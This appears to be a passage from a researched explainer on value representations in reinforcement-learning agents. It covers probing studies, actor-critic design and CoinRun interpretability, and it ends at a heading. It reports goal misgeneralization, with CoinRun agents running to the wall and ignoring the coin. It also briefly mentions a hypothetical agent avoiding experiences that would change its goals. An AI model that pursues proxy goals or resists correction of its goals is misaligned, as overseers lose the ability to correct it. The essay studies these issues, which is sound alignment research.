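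On 46 Atari games, Farebrother and colleagues froze the trained layers and used each game's real reward to train only a linear layer that estimates value. In many games, this agent, after 3.75 million steps of play, was competitive with DQN after 50 million. The frozen features also outperformed features learned by imitation or by predicting future states. Small networks did best when trained on ten or fewer artificial rewards, and the largest did best with 50 to 100.

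Each network played the game it was trained on, so this did not test transfer between games. But the image layers had never been trained on the game's real reward, and a linear reader could still use them to play well. So if a value probe fitted to a new game succeeds, that may show only that the features describe where play is heading.

### Carrying over the value reader

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) did keep the value reader, but only between versions of the same game. It used the variants that came on the original Atari cartridges: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. The Space Invaders variants can, for example, make the aliens invisible, speed up their bombs or widen the player's cannon.

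The researchers trained a Q-learning agent on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then ran the whole network on the other variants without further training. It usually did worse than agents trained on those variants, but often scored well above zero. After 10 million steps of fine-tuning on each variant, the network in most cases beat both the original network and a new agent trained for 10 million steps.

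Timed Breakout has the same physics as ordinary Breakout but displays a clock instead of the score. The agent trained on ordinary Breakout did better on some timed variants than agents trained on those variants for just as long. At least in Breakout, good play does not seem to depend on reading the score.

Even here, an agent can play well without estimating value correctly, because a Q-learning agent only needs to rank its actions. Suppose "left" and "right" are worth 5.0 and 5.2 in the basic game, but 2.0 and 2.2 in a variant with faster bombs. An agent that still estimates 5.0 and 5.2 there picks the better action but overestimates its expected success by more than a factor of two. The paper makes the related point that a change in a few states can alter the value of many others.

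Rusu and colleagues also ran the agent for each variant on every other variant of the same game. A similar test across different games would be much more informative about the format of value. The 40-game Q-network would suit this well because it has one value reader per game on top of shared late features. A researcher could apply the Breakout reader to moments from Freeway and measure how well its ranking of those moments matches the returns that followed, then repeat this for all 1,560 ordered pairs of games. If most readers worked, that would be strong evidence of a shared value format in this critic. Failures would be harder to interpret, as they are in the held-out-game test.

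## Does the policy's own torso represent value?

A value signal can work as a goal only if it influences the actor, but a decoupled agent's actor torso may never be trained to predict reward. The actor and critic can learn different goals, as they did in a CoinRun experiment described in the next section. Finding a shared value format in a critic would therefore be weak evidence of what the agent pursues unless the actor's torso represents value too.

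### Why an actor could do without value

To act well, an agent needs to know which option is best, but not how much reward is still to come. In Garcin and colleagues' assembly-line example, the agent gets more reward for correct decisions about parts than for mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode early. They define an optimal representation as the smallest set of internal states that doesn't reduce performance, so the actor needs only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject".

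The critic needs a separate state for each possible value. Suppose each correct decision earns 1, the discount is 0.9 and the agent makes no mistakes. The value is then about 4.10 with five parts left and 1 with one part left, whether the current part is good or defective. The critic's states therefore don't show whether the part is good, which the actor needs in order to decide. An actor that could see only those states would do best to reject every part, because rejecting at least keeps the episode going.

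*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. An agent moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers and loses 1 for each step it spends away from its goal. Its value depends only on its distance from the goal, so a network that stores this distance can compute value perfectly. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are equally far away and require opposite actions.

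They also tested this on tasks where a simulated robot moves cubes. One low-level policy used a description of the goal learned by predicting value, and the other used a description learned by choosing actions. Both received perfect intermediate goals, so planning errors could not explain any difference. The policy with the value-based description succeeded much less often, even though the value estimates rose reliably along the route to the goal. This experiment concerns how an agent encodes its goal, not everything an actor's torso extracts from a screen, but it shows that a description that supports good value estimates can still be a poor basis for choosing actions.

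There are also reasons to expect an actor to represent value. An agent that plans might estimate how good each outcome would be before choosing, although Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that their Sokoban agent stored separate values for alternative plans. Many facts that determine the best action, such as an enemy's position, also affect the return, so an actor's features could contain a lot of value information as a by-product.

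### How much value information each torso holds

Garcin and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a moment is equally likely to lead to a return of 0 or 10, and the features always reveal which, they carry one bit of information about the return. If the features are unrelated to the return, they carry none.

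The researchers trained PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG, a variant of PPG) agents on each of the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game. They trained each kind of agent both with a shared torso and with separate torsos. They also tested separate-torso agents on four simulated robot tasks with distracting videos in the background.

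After training, they sampled 4,096 moments of play and estimated the mutual information from the distances between nearby points, which doesn't require a linear reader. They measured value as the discounted reward that followed each moment, rather than the critic's estimate. The table gives the average changes for PPO on Procgen when the actor and critic have separate torsos.

| What the features carry information about | Actor's torso | Critic's torso |
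|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes match the assembly line example. Whether the current part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so an ideal actor's features would carry no information about which moment comes next. The critic has to track what remains in the level, so its features should carry information about the level and change predictably from one moment to the next.

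However, the comparison changes the training schedule as well as the architecture. The shared PPO agent made three training passes over each batch of experience, while with separate torsos the actor made one pass and the critic nine. Fewer passes give an actor less opportunity to memorise levels, so some of the 20% drop may come from the schedule.

#### Why the actor gained value information

The 37% rise in the actor is surprising because the separate actor was never trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting information about value from the screen, since its updates depend on the critic's estimates. Or the critic's influence might have led the agent into situations where the screen contains more information about value, so that even an unchanged torso would pick up more.

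To tell these apart, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the observations. The ratio was 89.3% with a shared torso and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The actor's torso was no better at extracting value, and the extra information came from the situations the agent encountered.

The fall in level information has the opposite explanation. The actor's torso extracted 65.2% of the available information when shared and 52.3% when separate. This 20% drop matches the one in the table, so the separate torso did discard more of the information.

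It is less certain that the critic caused the change in situations. An agent that always fails gets a return of 0 everywhere, so there is no value information to find. A better agent may produce more value information simply because its returns vary more. But the researchers also trained the critic with MICo, an extra objective that arranges features by differences in value. This usually increased the value information in the observations but generally lowered scores, so better play cannot explain the increase.

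These percentages suggest that an actor's torso can hold nearly as much value information as a critic's, which extracted 93.7% in the same PPO agents. They do not show that the actor learned to represent value, because an untrained torso that scrambled the picture without losing detail would also keep most of the information. The percentages may also be too high, because the estimator sometimes underestimates how much value information the raw screen contains.

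### Amounts of information are not directions

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether games share a value format, because it stays the same when features are rotated, stretched or reversed in sign. In the two-feature example, the features carry exactly the same amount of information about value in both games, but a probe trained on game A fails on game B. Each agent Garcin and colleagues studied also played only one game, so their averages describe 16 sets of separate networks.

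Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used probes to look for a direction that represents value in agents playing the Atari game Pong, and described the results as an initial exploration. They trained PPO agents to play two-player Pong, first against themselves and then against a mix of themselves and older versions. They mostly studied the most capable agent that had separate actor and critic networks.

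#### A value probe without labels

The researchers wanted a probe that could find value without being told what it was. They adapted contrast-consistent search, a method that uses pairs of inputs whose answers should be opposites. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a state s is worth 0.8 to one player, the same moment seen from the other side, s', should be worth −0.8. The probe f therefore minimises

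(f(s) + f(s'))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s')|)²]

The first part is zero when the two readings are opposites. The second part, weighted by α, prevents the probe from outputting 0 everywhere, which would also make the first part zero.

For some choices of the second part, this method found directions in the critic's late layers that looked like value. In the critic's earlier layers and in the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α did not help much. Only supervised probes, trained with the critic's output as the label, identified value in the policy network.

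The loss function probably explains much of this. A feature that is 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side has a loss of exactly 0, because the two players' readings are always opposites of size 1. A probe that outputs the true value does worse in an undecided rally, where the value is typically something like 0.1 for one player and −0.1 for the other. The first part of its loss is 0, but the second is 1.62α, not much better than the 2α for a probe that always outputs 0. The agent's critic predicted nearly even values until the ball had passed a paddle, so undecided moments were common. The method therefore favours ball position over value even if the policy network represents both.

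The unsupervised probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the policy does not represent value. The supervised probe's success is also weak evidence that the policy represents value. The architecture did not guarantee this success, because the labels came from the critic's network and the features from the actor's. But if the critic's estimate changes mainly when the ball passes a paddle, the probe could succeed just by detecting that event, which is visible on the screen.

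Dumas and colleagues judged their probes by looking at visualisations, and acknowledge that they computed no quantitative score against either the true discounted reward or the agent's own value estimates. They also did not examine their agents with shared torsos, and did not thoroughly test the normalisation meant to remove the ball features.

A commenter suggested that it would be more informative to edit the game so that the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts, then see whether the probe's output changes as expected reward would. Comparing the probe with one trained on an untrained copy of the network would also help. The unsupervised method would be harder to extend to most Atari and Procgen games because they have no opponent whose value is the exact negative of the player's.

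### Does value in the actor help or hurt?

Researchers disagree about whether to put value information into the actor deliberately. A training method that does so could create a value format that the actor would not otherwise learn.

#### The case against

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus illustrate their argument against shared torsos with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The levels start in essentially the same situation but have different backgrounds. In both, the agent should move right, and it earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With Procgen's usual discount of 0.999, the starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

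Only the background distinguishes these two openings, so a critic that predicts both values accurately has to associate each background with a level length. If the critic shares its torso with the actor, the actor's features will also depend on the background. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the level's identity only to the critic.

Raileanu and Fergus tracked agents' value estimates through one Ninja level. The estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during the episode, which suggests that the agent encoded how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels generalised better, and its estimates did not rise this way. The number of training levels varies in this comparison, as it does in the correlation Raileanu and Fergus report between critic error and test scores, so neither can establish that accurate value prediction harms generalisation.

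Their method, DAAC, is a better test. It uses separate networks, but trains the actor's torso to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value of the state. The advantage depends much less on the level's length than the value does. In the Ninja example, one wasted step lowers the return by about 0.01 in both levels, although the levels' values differ by 0.25.

On four games, DAAC did better than an otherwise similar agent whose actor's torso predicted value. A variant, IDAAC, also trains the actor's torso so that a second network cannot tell which of two moments came first in an episode. This removes information about time left, one of the main confounds for a value probe. IDAAC's average score on new levels was 163.7% of PPO's, compared with 162.3% for DAAC, so removing this information made little measurable difference in agents whose actor did not predict value.

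#### The case for

Cobbe and colleagues' PPG method deliberately puts value information into the actor's torso through an extra value head. After every 32 rounds of PPO, it trains this head with six passes over all the data from those rounds, while a penalty keeps the actor's choices close to what they were before.

Cobbe and colleagues report that sharing features between the actor and critic is critical in Procgen, where PPO did far worse with fully separate networks than with a shared one. Raileanu and Fergus suggest this is because the actor's own training signal is sparse and noisy, while value errors provide a denser signal for learning visual features. However, training on value too often harmed PPG's performance, and Cobbe and colleagues conjecture that each round of it interferes with the actor.

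Garcin and colleagues found the opposite for PPO. Separating the torsos improved scores on both training and new levels, and a separate-torso agent beat a shared-torso agent with four times as many parameters. The training schedules may explain the difference, because they gave the critic nine passes per batch and the actor only one, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

Cobbe and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned, whereas Raileanu and Fergus mainly cared about performance on new levels. This difference does not fully resolve the disagreement, because PPG also generalises well. In a Procgen competition, the top two teams for generalisation both used variants of PPG (*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 2021).

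Direct comparisons of PPG and DAAC give conflicting rankings. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) repeated the comparison, also training on 200 levels per game and testing on new ones. The table gives average scores on new levels as percentages of PPO's score.

| Method | What the actor's torso learns to predict | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
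|---|---|---|---|
| DAAC | Advantage | 162.3% | 136.7% |
| PPG | Value | 152.2% | 160.3% |
| DCPG | Value, with delayed updates | Not tested | 184.5% |

Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game, and they note that the original DAAC results used different settings for each. The benefit of predicting advantages may therefore depend on tuning, which weakens the case for keeping value out of the actor.

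#### Delaying the critic

Moon and colleagues' DCPG puts the actor and critic back on one torso. The actor learns from each new batch while a penalty limits changes to the critic's estimates. The critic trains less often, on data from many batches at once, while another penalty limits changes to the actor's choices.

Their motivation was that critics tend to memorise. They checked, for pairs of states, whether an update that improves the value estimate for one also improves it for the other. This agreement fell as the number of training levels increased towards 200. With a fixed number of steps, more levels mean less experience per level, so the critic relies more on memorising individual states. Delayed updates made the agreement higher than in PPG.

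DCPG's success might have come from better advantages instead of better features. To check, Moon and colleagues gave the agent a second critic with its own torso, trained as in PPG, and used it only to compute advantages. The delayed critic then only shaped the actor's features. This agent still did better than PPG on new levels, which suggests that how the torso is trained on value affects how well the actor generalises.

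### Which value information helps

Garcin and colleagues propose that the results conflict because value information has two parts. For features Z, value V and level L, they write

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

They call the first term level-invariant information and the bracket level-specific information. The fact that an approaching enemy lowers the expected return is mostly level-invariant, while the fact that a black background means a short level is level-specific. On this account, level-invariant information helps the actor, and level-specific information encourages it to memorise levels.

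They also prove that level information limits how badly an actor can overfit. The gap between its average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z; L) / n)

where n is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest possible size of a value. In CoinRun, the largest value is 10, so D is 20. With 200 levels, features that identify the level perfectly carry ln 200, or about 5.3, units of information, and the gap is at most 4.6 points. Cutting that information by 20% lowers the limit to about 4.1. The limit is loose, and an actor can carry level information without using it harmfully.

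The proposed explanation for PPG's success is that it learns value from more varied data. Ordinary PPO with a shared torso learns value from one small batch at a time, which may contain few levels, while PPG uses a pool 32 times as large. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) examines PPG's design across all 16 games and finds that frequent value training and few passes over the data work just as well, as long as the data stay diverse and the penalty that protects the actor stays strong.

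Garcin and colleagues repeated the data diversity test while tracking information in the actor's features. Level information increased mainly because of extra training updates. Value information and scores rose only when the batches for value training were large and diverse. This supports their explanation, although they did not measure the two parts of value information separately in this test.

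Their other experiments suggest that value has no special role. With MICo, the PPO actor extracted 98.6% of the available value information, up from 90.1%, but it also extracted 84.7% of the level information, up from 52.3%, and its scores generally fell. Training the actor to predict what happens next reduced the proportion of value information it extracted, from 94.1% to 89.5% in PPG and from 92.3% to 80.9% in DCPG, but tended to improve scores in both. They hypothesize that learning level-invariant information matters more for the actor than which quantity that information describes.

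Level information alone does not predict generalisation either. PPG's separate actor extracted 75.5% of the available level information and PPO's shared torso extracted 65.2%, yet PPG scored higher on new levels.

The label "level-invariant" could also mislead someone looking for a shared value format. The first term, I(Z; V | L), measures how well a reader that already knows the level could recover value. Suppose value v is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a single feature equals v in level 1 and 1 − v in level 2. A reader that knows the level can recover value perfectly, so this term reaches its maximum of one bit. Without knowing the level, the reader learns nothing about value from the feature, because a 1 means success in one level and failure in the other.

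A direct test would train a probe on the actor's features from some levels of a game and apply it to other levels, as a smaller version of the held-out-game test. Success would show a shared value format within that game, but not across games.

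## Does a critic track success, or features that usually go with it?

A value probe that works on every level of a game may be tracking a feature that accompanies success on those levels, rather than success itself. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the far right end, next to a wall. A critic that gives high values near the coin therefore makes the same predictions throughout training as one that gives high values near the wall. Researchers have looked inside CoinRun critics to see which features they use, and have moved the coin to see what happens when it is no longer next to the wall.

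### Tracing a value estimate back to the screen

An interpretability team that included Jacob Hilton published a detailed study of a CoinRun agent in 2020. They trained one network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network has no memory and uses a single image to produce action probabilities and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the team read the value estimate as the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for time.

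To find out what determines this value estimate, they used attribution, which measures how much each activation in a hidden layer raised or lowered the output for a particular image. In its simplest form, attribution multiplies an activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. If a neuron's activation is 2, and the value estimate rises by 0.03 for each increase of 1 in that activation, the neuron contributes about 0.06.

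The team studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer preserves the layout of the screen, so every contribution has a location. Its individual channels are hard to interpret, so they recorded its activations on a few thousand images and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations at each location as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They labelled each pattern by looking at the patches of screen where it was strongest. Some patterns matched coins, buzzsaws or the ends of platforms, and others mixed several objects.

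With these labels, the team could show which objects raised or lowered the value estimate at each moment of play, and could explain some sudden errors. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. It once fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

### Checking the explanation by editing the network

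If the labels are right, removing the buzzsaw pattern should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change little else. To test this, the team edited the weights by hand, and they also made a second version blind to enemies moving left. They ran each network on 10,000 levels, and the table gives the percentage that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
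|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is unsurprising, since enemies can turn around. But the edits only partly blinded the network. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did with visible buzzsaws. The edited network must therefore have other ways of detecting them.

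These edits show that the policy depends on hazard detectors that the team found by studying the value estimate. They don't show that the policy depends on the value estimate itself, because both outputs come from the same network and can use the same detectors. The team edited only hazards, so the experiment did not test how much the coin affects the agent's behaviour.

The team found that training on more levels made the network's features easier to interpret. Networks trained on 100 levels finished about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged on average 20% of their features to be interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, these figures rose to 99% and 84%. The team calls the ratings subjective, but the trend is large. With 100 levels, the value estimate also rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised the number of steps left. Extra levels can fix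 this memorisation, but they can't teach the network to value the coin rather than the wall if every level puts the two together.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

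They then compared the critic's average value estimate across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the maps alone can't rule out some role for the coin.

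Some of this is compatible with an accurate critic, because value depends on the current policy. If an agent usually runs past coins, seeing one in an unusual place should add little to its value estimate. But an agent at the end wall with no coin there will almost certainly earn nothing, so an accurate estimate would be close to 0. The high estimates near the wall are wrong even for the agent's current policy.

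A small example shows how training could produce them. Suppose a critic estimates value as a weighted sum of two features. One is 1 when the coin is in view, and the other is 3 when the end wall is in view, because the wall fills more of the screen. In training, the coin and wall always appear together, and the value when they do is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so the wall's weight is always three times the coin's. Training ends with weights of 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall.

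On ordinary levels, the critic's estimate is exactly right, because the coin contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the wall contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which add up to 1. On a test level, the same critic gives a bare wall a value of 0.9 and a coin in the open a value of 0.1. A few training levels with a bare wall would correct the error, because the critic would estimate 0.9 and the actual return would be 0.

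### Hilton's comments on the evidence

In June 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues published an earlier version of this work as a forum post. They used the 2020 team's tools to look for the coin in the value estimate. On levels where the coin had been moved, the tools generally gave it no positive attribution. The original analysis had found one clear coin pattern, but when the researchers recomputed the patterns from play on these levels, coins appeared in several patterns, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

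They also ran the 2020 team's network on the modified levels, and its policy ignored the coin as well, even though its value estimate had responded to coins on ordinary levels.

Hilton agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was clearly heading for the end of the level, but he raised four issues with the interpretability analysis:

- The network came from the original version of CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into a corner of the image, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't. The test images were therefore more unfamiliar than the researchers may have realised.
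- The researchers used the modified levels both to choose the patterns and to measure attribution. The coin pattern might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it. Choosing the patterns on ordinary levels would test this.
- A drop in the coin's attribution could mean that the early layers detected the coin less strongly or that the later layers gave it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.
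- The method displays the most extreme examples of each pattern, so coins can fill the display even if the pattern responds to them only slightly.

Koch and colleagues did not reply in the thread. The later paper's comparison of 950 images avoids most of these problems because it uses agents trained on Procgen levels and compares the critic's output directly, without choosing or labelling patterns. It leaves Hilton's third point open, since the output can't show where in the network the coin's influence disappears.

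The coin detector itself may have depended on the wall. The shape that the 2020 network wrongly detected as a coin was next to a wall, where every coin had been in training. Koch and colleagues likewise concluded that the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on the surroundings. One false detection is weak evidence, but it shows why it is risky to label a pattern "coin" after seeing only ordinary levels.

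### Actor and critic disagree at the wall

The actor could have learned to go to the wall too, or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. If the actor had generalised as the critic did, the agent should have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

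The actor and critic in these agents are two heads on one shared convolutional network, but they did not generalise in the same way.

This can happen because PPO trains the critic and the actor to do different things. The critic learns which images tend to come before a reward, and the end wall is a very good predictor. The actor learns which actions to make more likely, and near the end of a training level the useful action was nearly always to go right. No part of PPO trains the actor to look for images that the critic rates highly.

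Neither the actor nor the critic had trained on an image from beyond the wall, so the experiment compares how the two extrapolate. It doesn't show that they disagree on ordinary levels, where moving right, approaching the wall and approaching the coin are nearly the same thing. But disagreement in unfamiliar settings is what matters when a researcher wants to use a critic to predict an agent's goals. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralise in this way even if the critic had learned the true value.

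### A shared format could be a format for stand-ins

The same problem could arise across games. A probe that passes the held-out-game test might be detecting clocks, life counters, or features such as "the agent has recently reached a new part of the map" or "few enemies are left". The agent would then have a common format for a feature that usually goes with success, rather than for expected success.

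Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game shows how a feature that usually accompanies success can stand in for it. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent encountered them more often than it received rewards. They studied only the agent's behaviour in this experiment, but a critic trained on the same levels would plausibly learn to raise its estimate with every key.

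Training on many games might make a critic rely less on some features that usually go with success. An end wall predicts reward in CoinRun but not in Pong, so a signal that works in both has to be more abstract. However, a network that recognises which game it is playing can use a different feature in each, and variety within a game doesn't always help much. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large, whereas varying 2% of the levels made a big difference in CoinRun.

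The held-out-game test would therefore be better if it included altered games in which likely stand-ins no longer predict reward. The researcher would move the coin or add useless keys, let the agent play on from many points, and check whether the probe's readings follow the returns or the stand-in. The returns have to be measured in the altered game, because labels taken from the critic would contain its mistakes.

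### From a value signal to a general goal

Now suppose that a signal passes even this test. The argument that it amounts to a general goal needs three premises:

1. The agent has a signal that tracks expected success in every game.
2. The policy's choices depend on this signal.
3. In new situations, the agent chooses actions because they are likely to raise the signal.

No published experiment has established the first premise for a multi-game actor-critic agent, and in the permeable wall case the critic's signal failed to predict the policy's choices. There is also a large gap between the second premise and the third, because the value of the current state gives no reason to prefer one action over another. If the signal is 0.8 now and would be 0.9 after a step left and 0.7 after a step right, the agent can seek the higher signal only if it can predict the signal after each action.

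Some agents are designed to compare the expected success of their options. One answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion from 2024, gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead. At each step of its search, it selects the move with the highest sum of an estimated value and an exploration bonus. The estimated value is an average over the positions that the search has reached through that move. AlphaZero therefore makes this comparison even in positions it has never seen. An ordinary PPO agent has no such search step, so any such comparison would have to develop inside its policy network during training.

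An agent can also have a goal without any value signal. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, asking whether a goal-directed agent or a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it would be more likely to take a given path. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. By this standard, "go right" in CoinRun may be a goal even if the policy never represents expected success.

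*Two notions of a goal* (2025) makes a related distinction between target states, which an agent's actions steer towards, and success metrics, which judge how well it has done. The post notes that once training stops, the agent acts but no longer learns. A critic's estimate belongs with the success metrics. The CoinRun agent's critic judged its actions during training, but the behaviour that remained afterwards was running right.

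### The objection that reward only shapes the agent

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the most general version of this objection. He argues that reward changes an agent's network so that some actions become more likely in some situations, and that this process does not automatically make the agent want reward. He limits the claim to methods such as PPO that adjust the policy directly and don't learn a model for planning.

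One of his examples is a robot that a human trains by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to press it, because its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button.

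Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. This happened in CoinRun, where getting reward, reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right went together in training, and the policy learned to move right.

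The objection applies even more directly to value than to reward. In the earlier coin example, the critic's estimate affected how much more probable "run right" became, but training could change the actor in this way without the actor computing the estimate, the return or the advantage. After training, the actor could run right without containing any estimate of success.

This means that having a value signal doesn't imply having the corresponding goal, although a particular agent could have both. Turner says that reward can be an agent's target and that some people seem to care about it for its own sake. Finding out whether a policy pursues expected success would require experiments on that policy.

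### Replies to the objection

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to do better than a policy of trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies would do equally well only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition.

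The result with 2% of coins moved gives this reply some support, because it shows that training can replace one objective with another once pursuing the first reduces reward. But reaching the coin and getting the reward were still the same event in those levels, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the improved agent was pursuing coins or reward.

Steven Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that an agent need not end up trying to maximise reward. He thinks that if reward and task completion go together in an agent's early experience, it could come to want reward, task completion or both, and that it is generally hard to predict which. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its own training might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. A CoinRun agent is unlikely to do this, because it has no memory and no way to represent its own training.

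Wei Dai described how an agent that receives its reward as an input might become a reward seeker. It might notice that the reward depends on its behaviour and try to increase it, and training would then reinforce the attempt. Quintin Pope replied that such training can't reinforce something the agent has never tried. If the actor and critic share a torso, the policy could similarly learn to use a value estimate in the actor's features. This would be easier to learn if the estimate were a clear signal in the same format in every game, because the policy would otherwise have to learn to use it again for each game.

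Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that trained systems will pursue reward directly, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen behaviour that uses the concept. A game-playing agent that starts from random weights has no such concept at first, but one that had learned a general value signal before training on new games would be in a somewhat similar position to a language model.

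In the 2024 discussion, Seth Herd suggests that the critic used to train a language model might develop a very general representation of whatever brings the system reward. This is the closest anyone in these exchanges comes to proposing a shared value signal. Herd isn't worried about such a representation, because he expects it to appear long after the system has acquired other goals. He is unsure whether the critic remains in use after training. If designers remove the critic, as they can with an ordinary actor-critic agent, its general representation could influence behaviour only through features the actor also has.

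The writer Gwern gives the strongest counterexample in the same discussion. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the rewards are swapped after training stops, it keeps pulling left forever. A recurrent network, which has memory, can be trained by the same method with its reward history as input while the rewards swap from time to time. After training, when its weights no longer change, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changing to the rewarded one. The training method doesn't plan or represent reward, but it has produced a network that works out which lever is rewarded and pulls it.

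The recurrent network and the CoinRun agents differ in the information they receive and the variety of their training. If the same lever had always given the reward, the recurrent network could have done equally well by ignoring its reward history. The CoinRun agents had no memory and no input about past rewards, and the coin never moved during training, so they had no need to find out what brings reward. An agent with memory that has to work out the objective anew in each of many games is a much better candidate for having a general goal.

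## What was found inside an agent trained on a huge range of generated games?

An agent that faces a new objective in every game has more reason to develop a general signal of success than the single-game agents discussed so far. Even AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, trained separately on each, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes. To train one agent on a vast number of games, DeepMind built XLand, a 3D environment where a program generates the maps and objectives. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent and analyses its internal states. Unlike Gwern's recurrent network, this agent receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work out what the goal is.

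### Goals made from simple conditions

An XLand game has up to three players on a walled map of platforms and ramps. They can carry coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent gets a first-person image, some information about what it is holding, and its own goal, but not the other players' goals.

Each goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of conditions that must all hold at once. A condition is that one thing is, or isn't, near, on, seeing or holding another. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". The researchers used 212 conditions and estimate that these allow more than 10¹⁸ goals with three options of three conditions each.

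The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step when at least one option in its goal holds in full, and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 in XLand therefore always means that the goal holds now, whereas a point in Atari can stand for almost anything. Value is the expected discounted number of steps on which the goal holds. With the training discount of 0.99, a state early in an episode has a value of about 100 if the goal already holds and the agent can keep it that way, whether the goal is to hide or to carry a sphere.

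Despite this common meaning, some games offer much larger rewards than others. An agent that starts next to the sphere it must hold can earn far more than one that must take it from an opponent, and the best achievable return can differ between tasks by an order of magnitude. The researchers therefore judged the agent by its score relative to an estimate of the best possible score in each game. During training, they used the single-task version of PopArt, which keeps one running average and standard deviation for all games.

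### Value consistency

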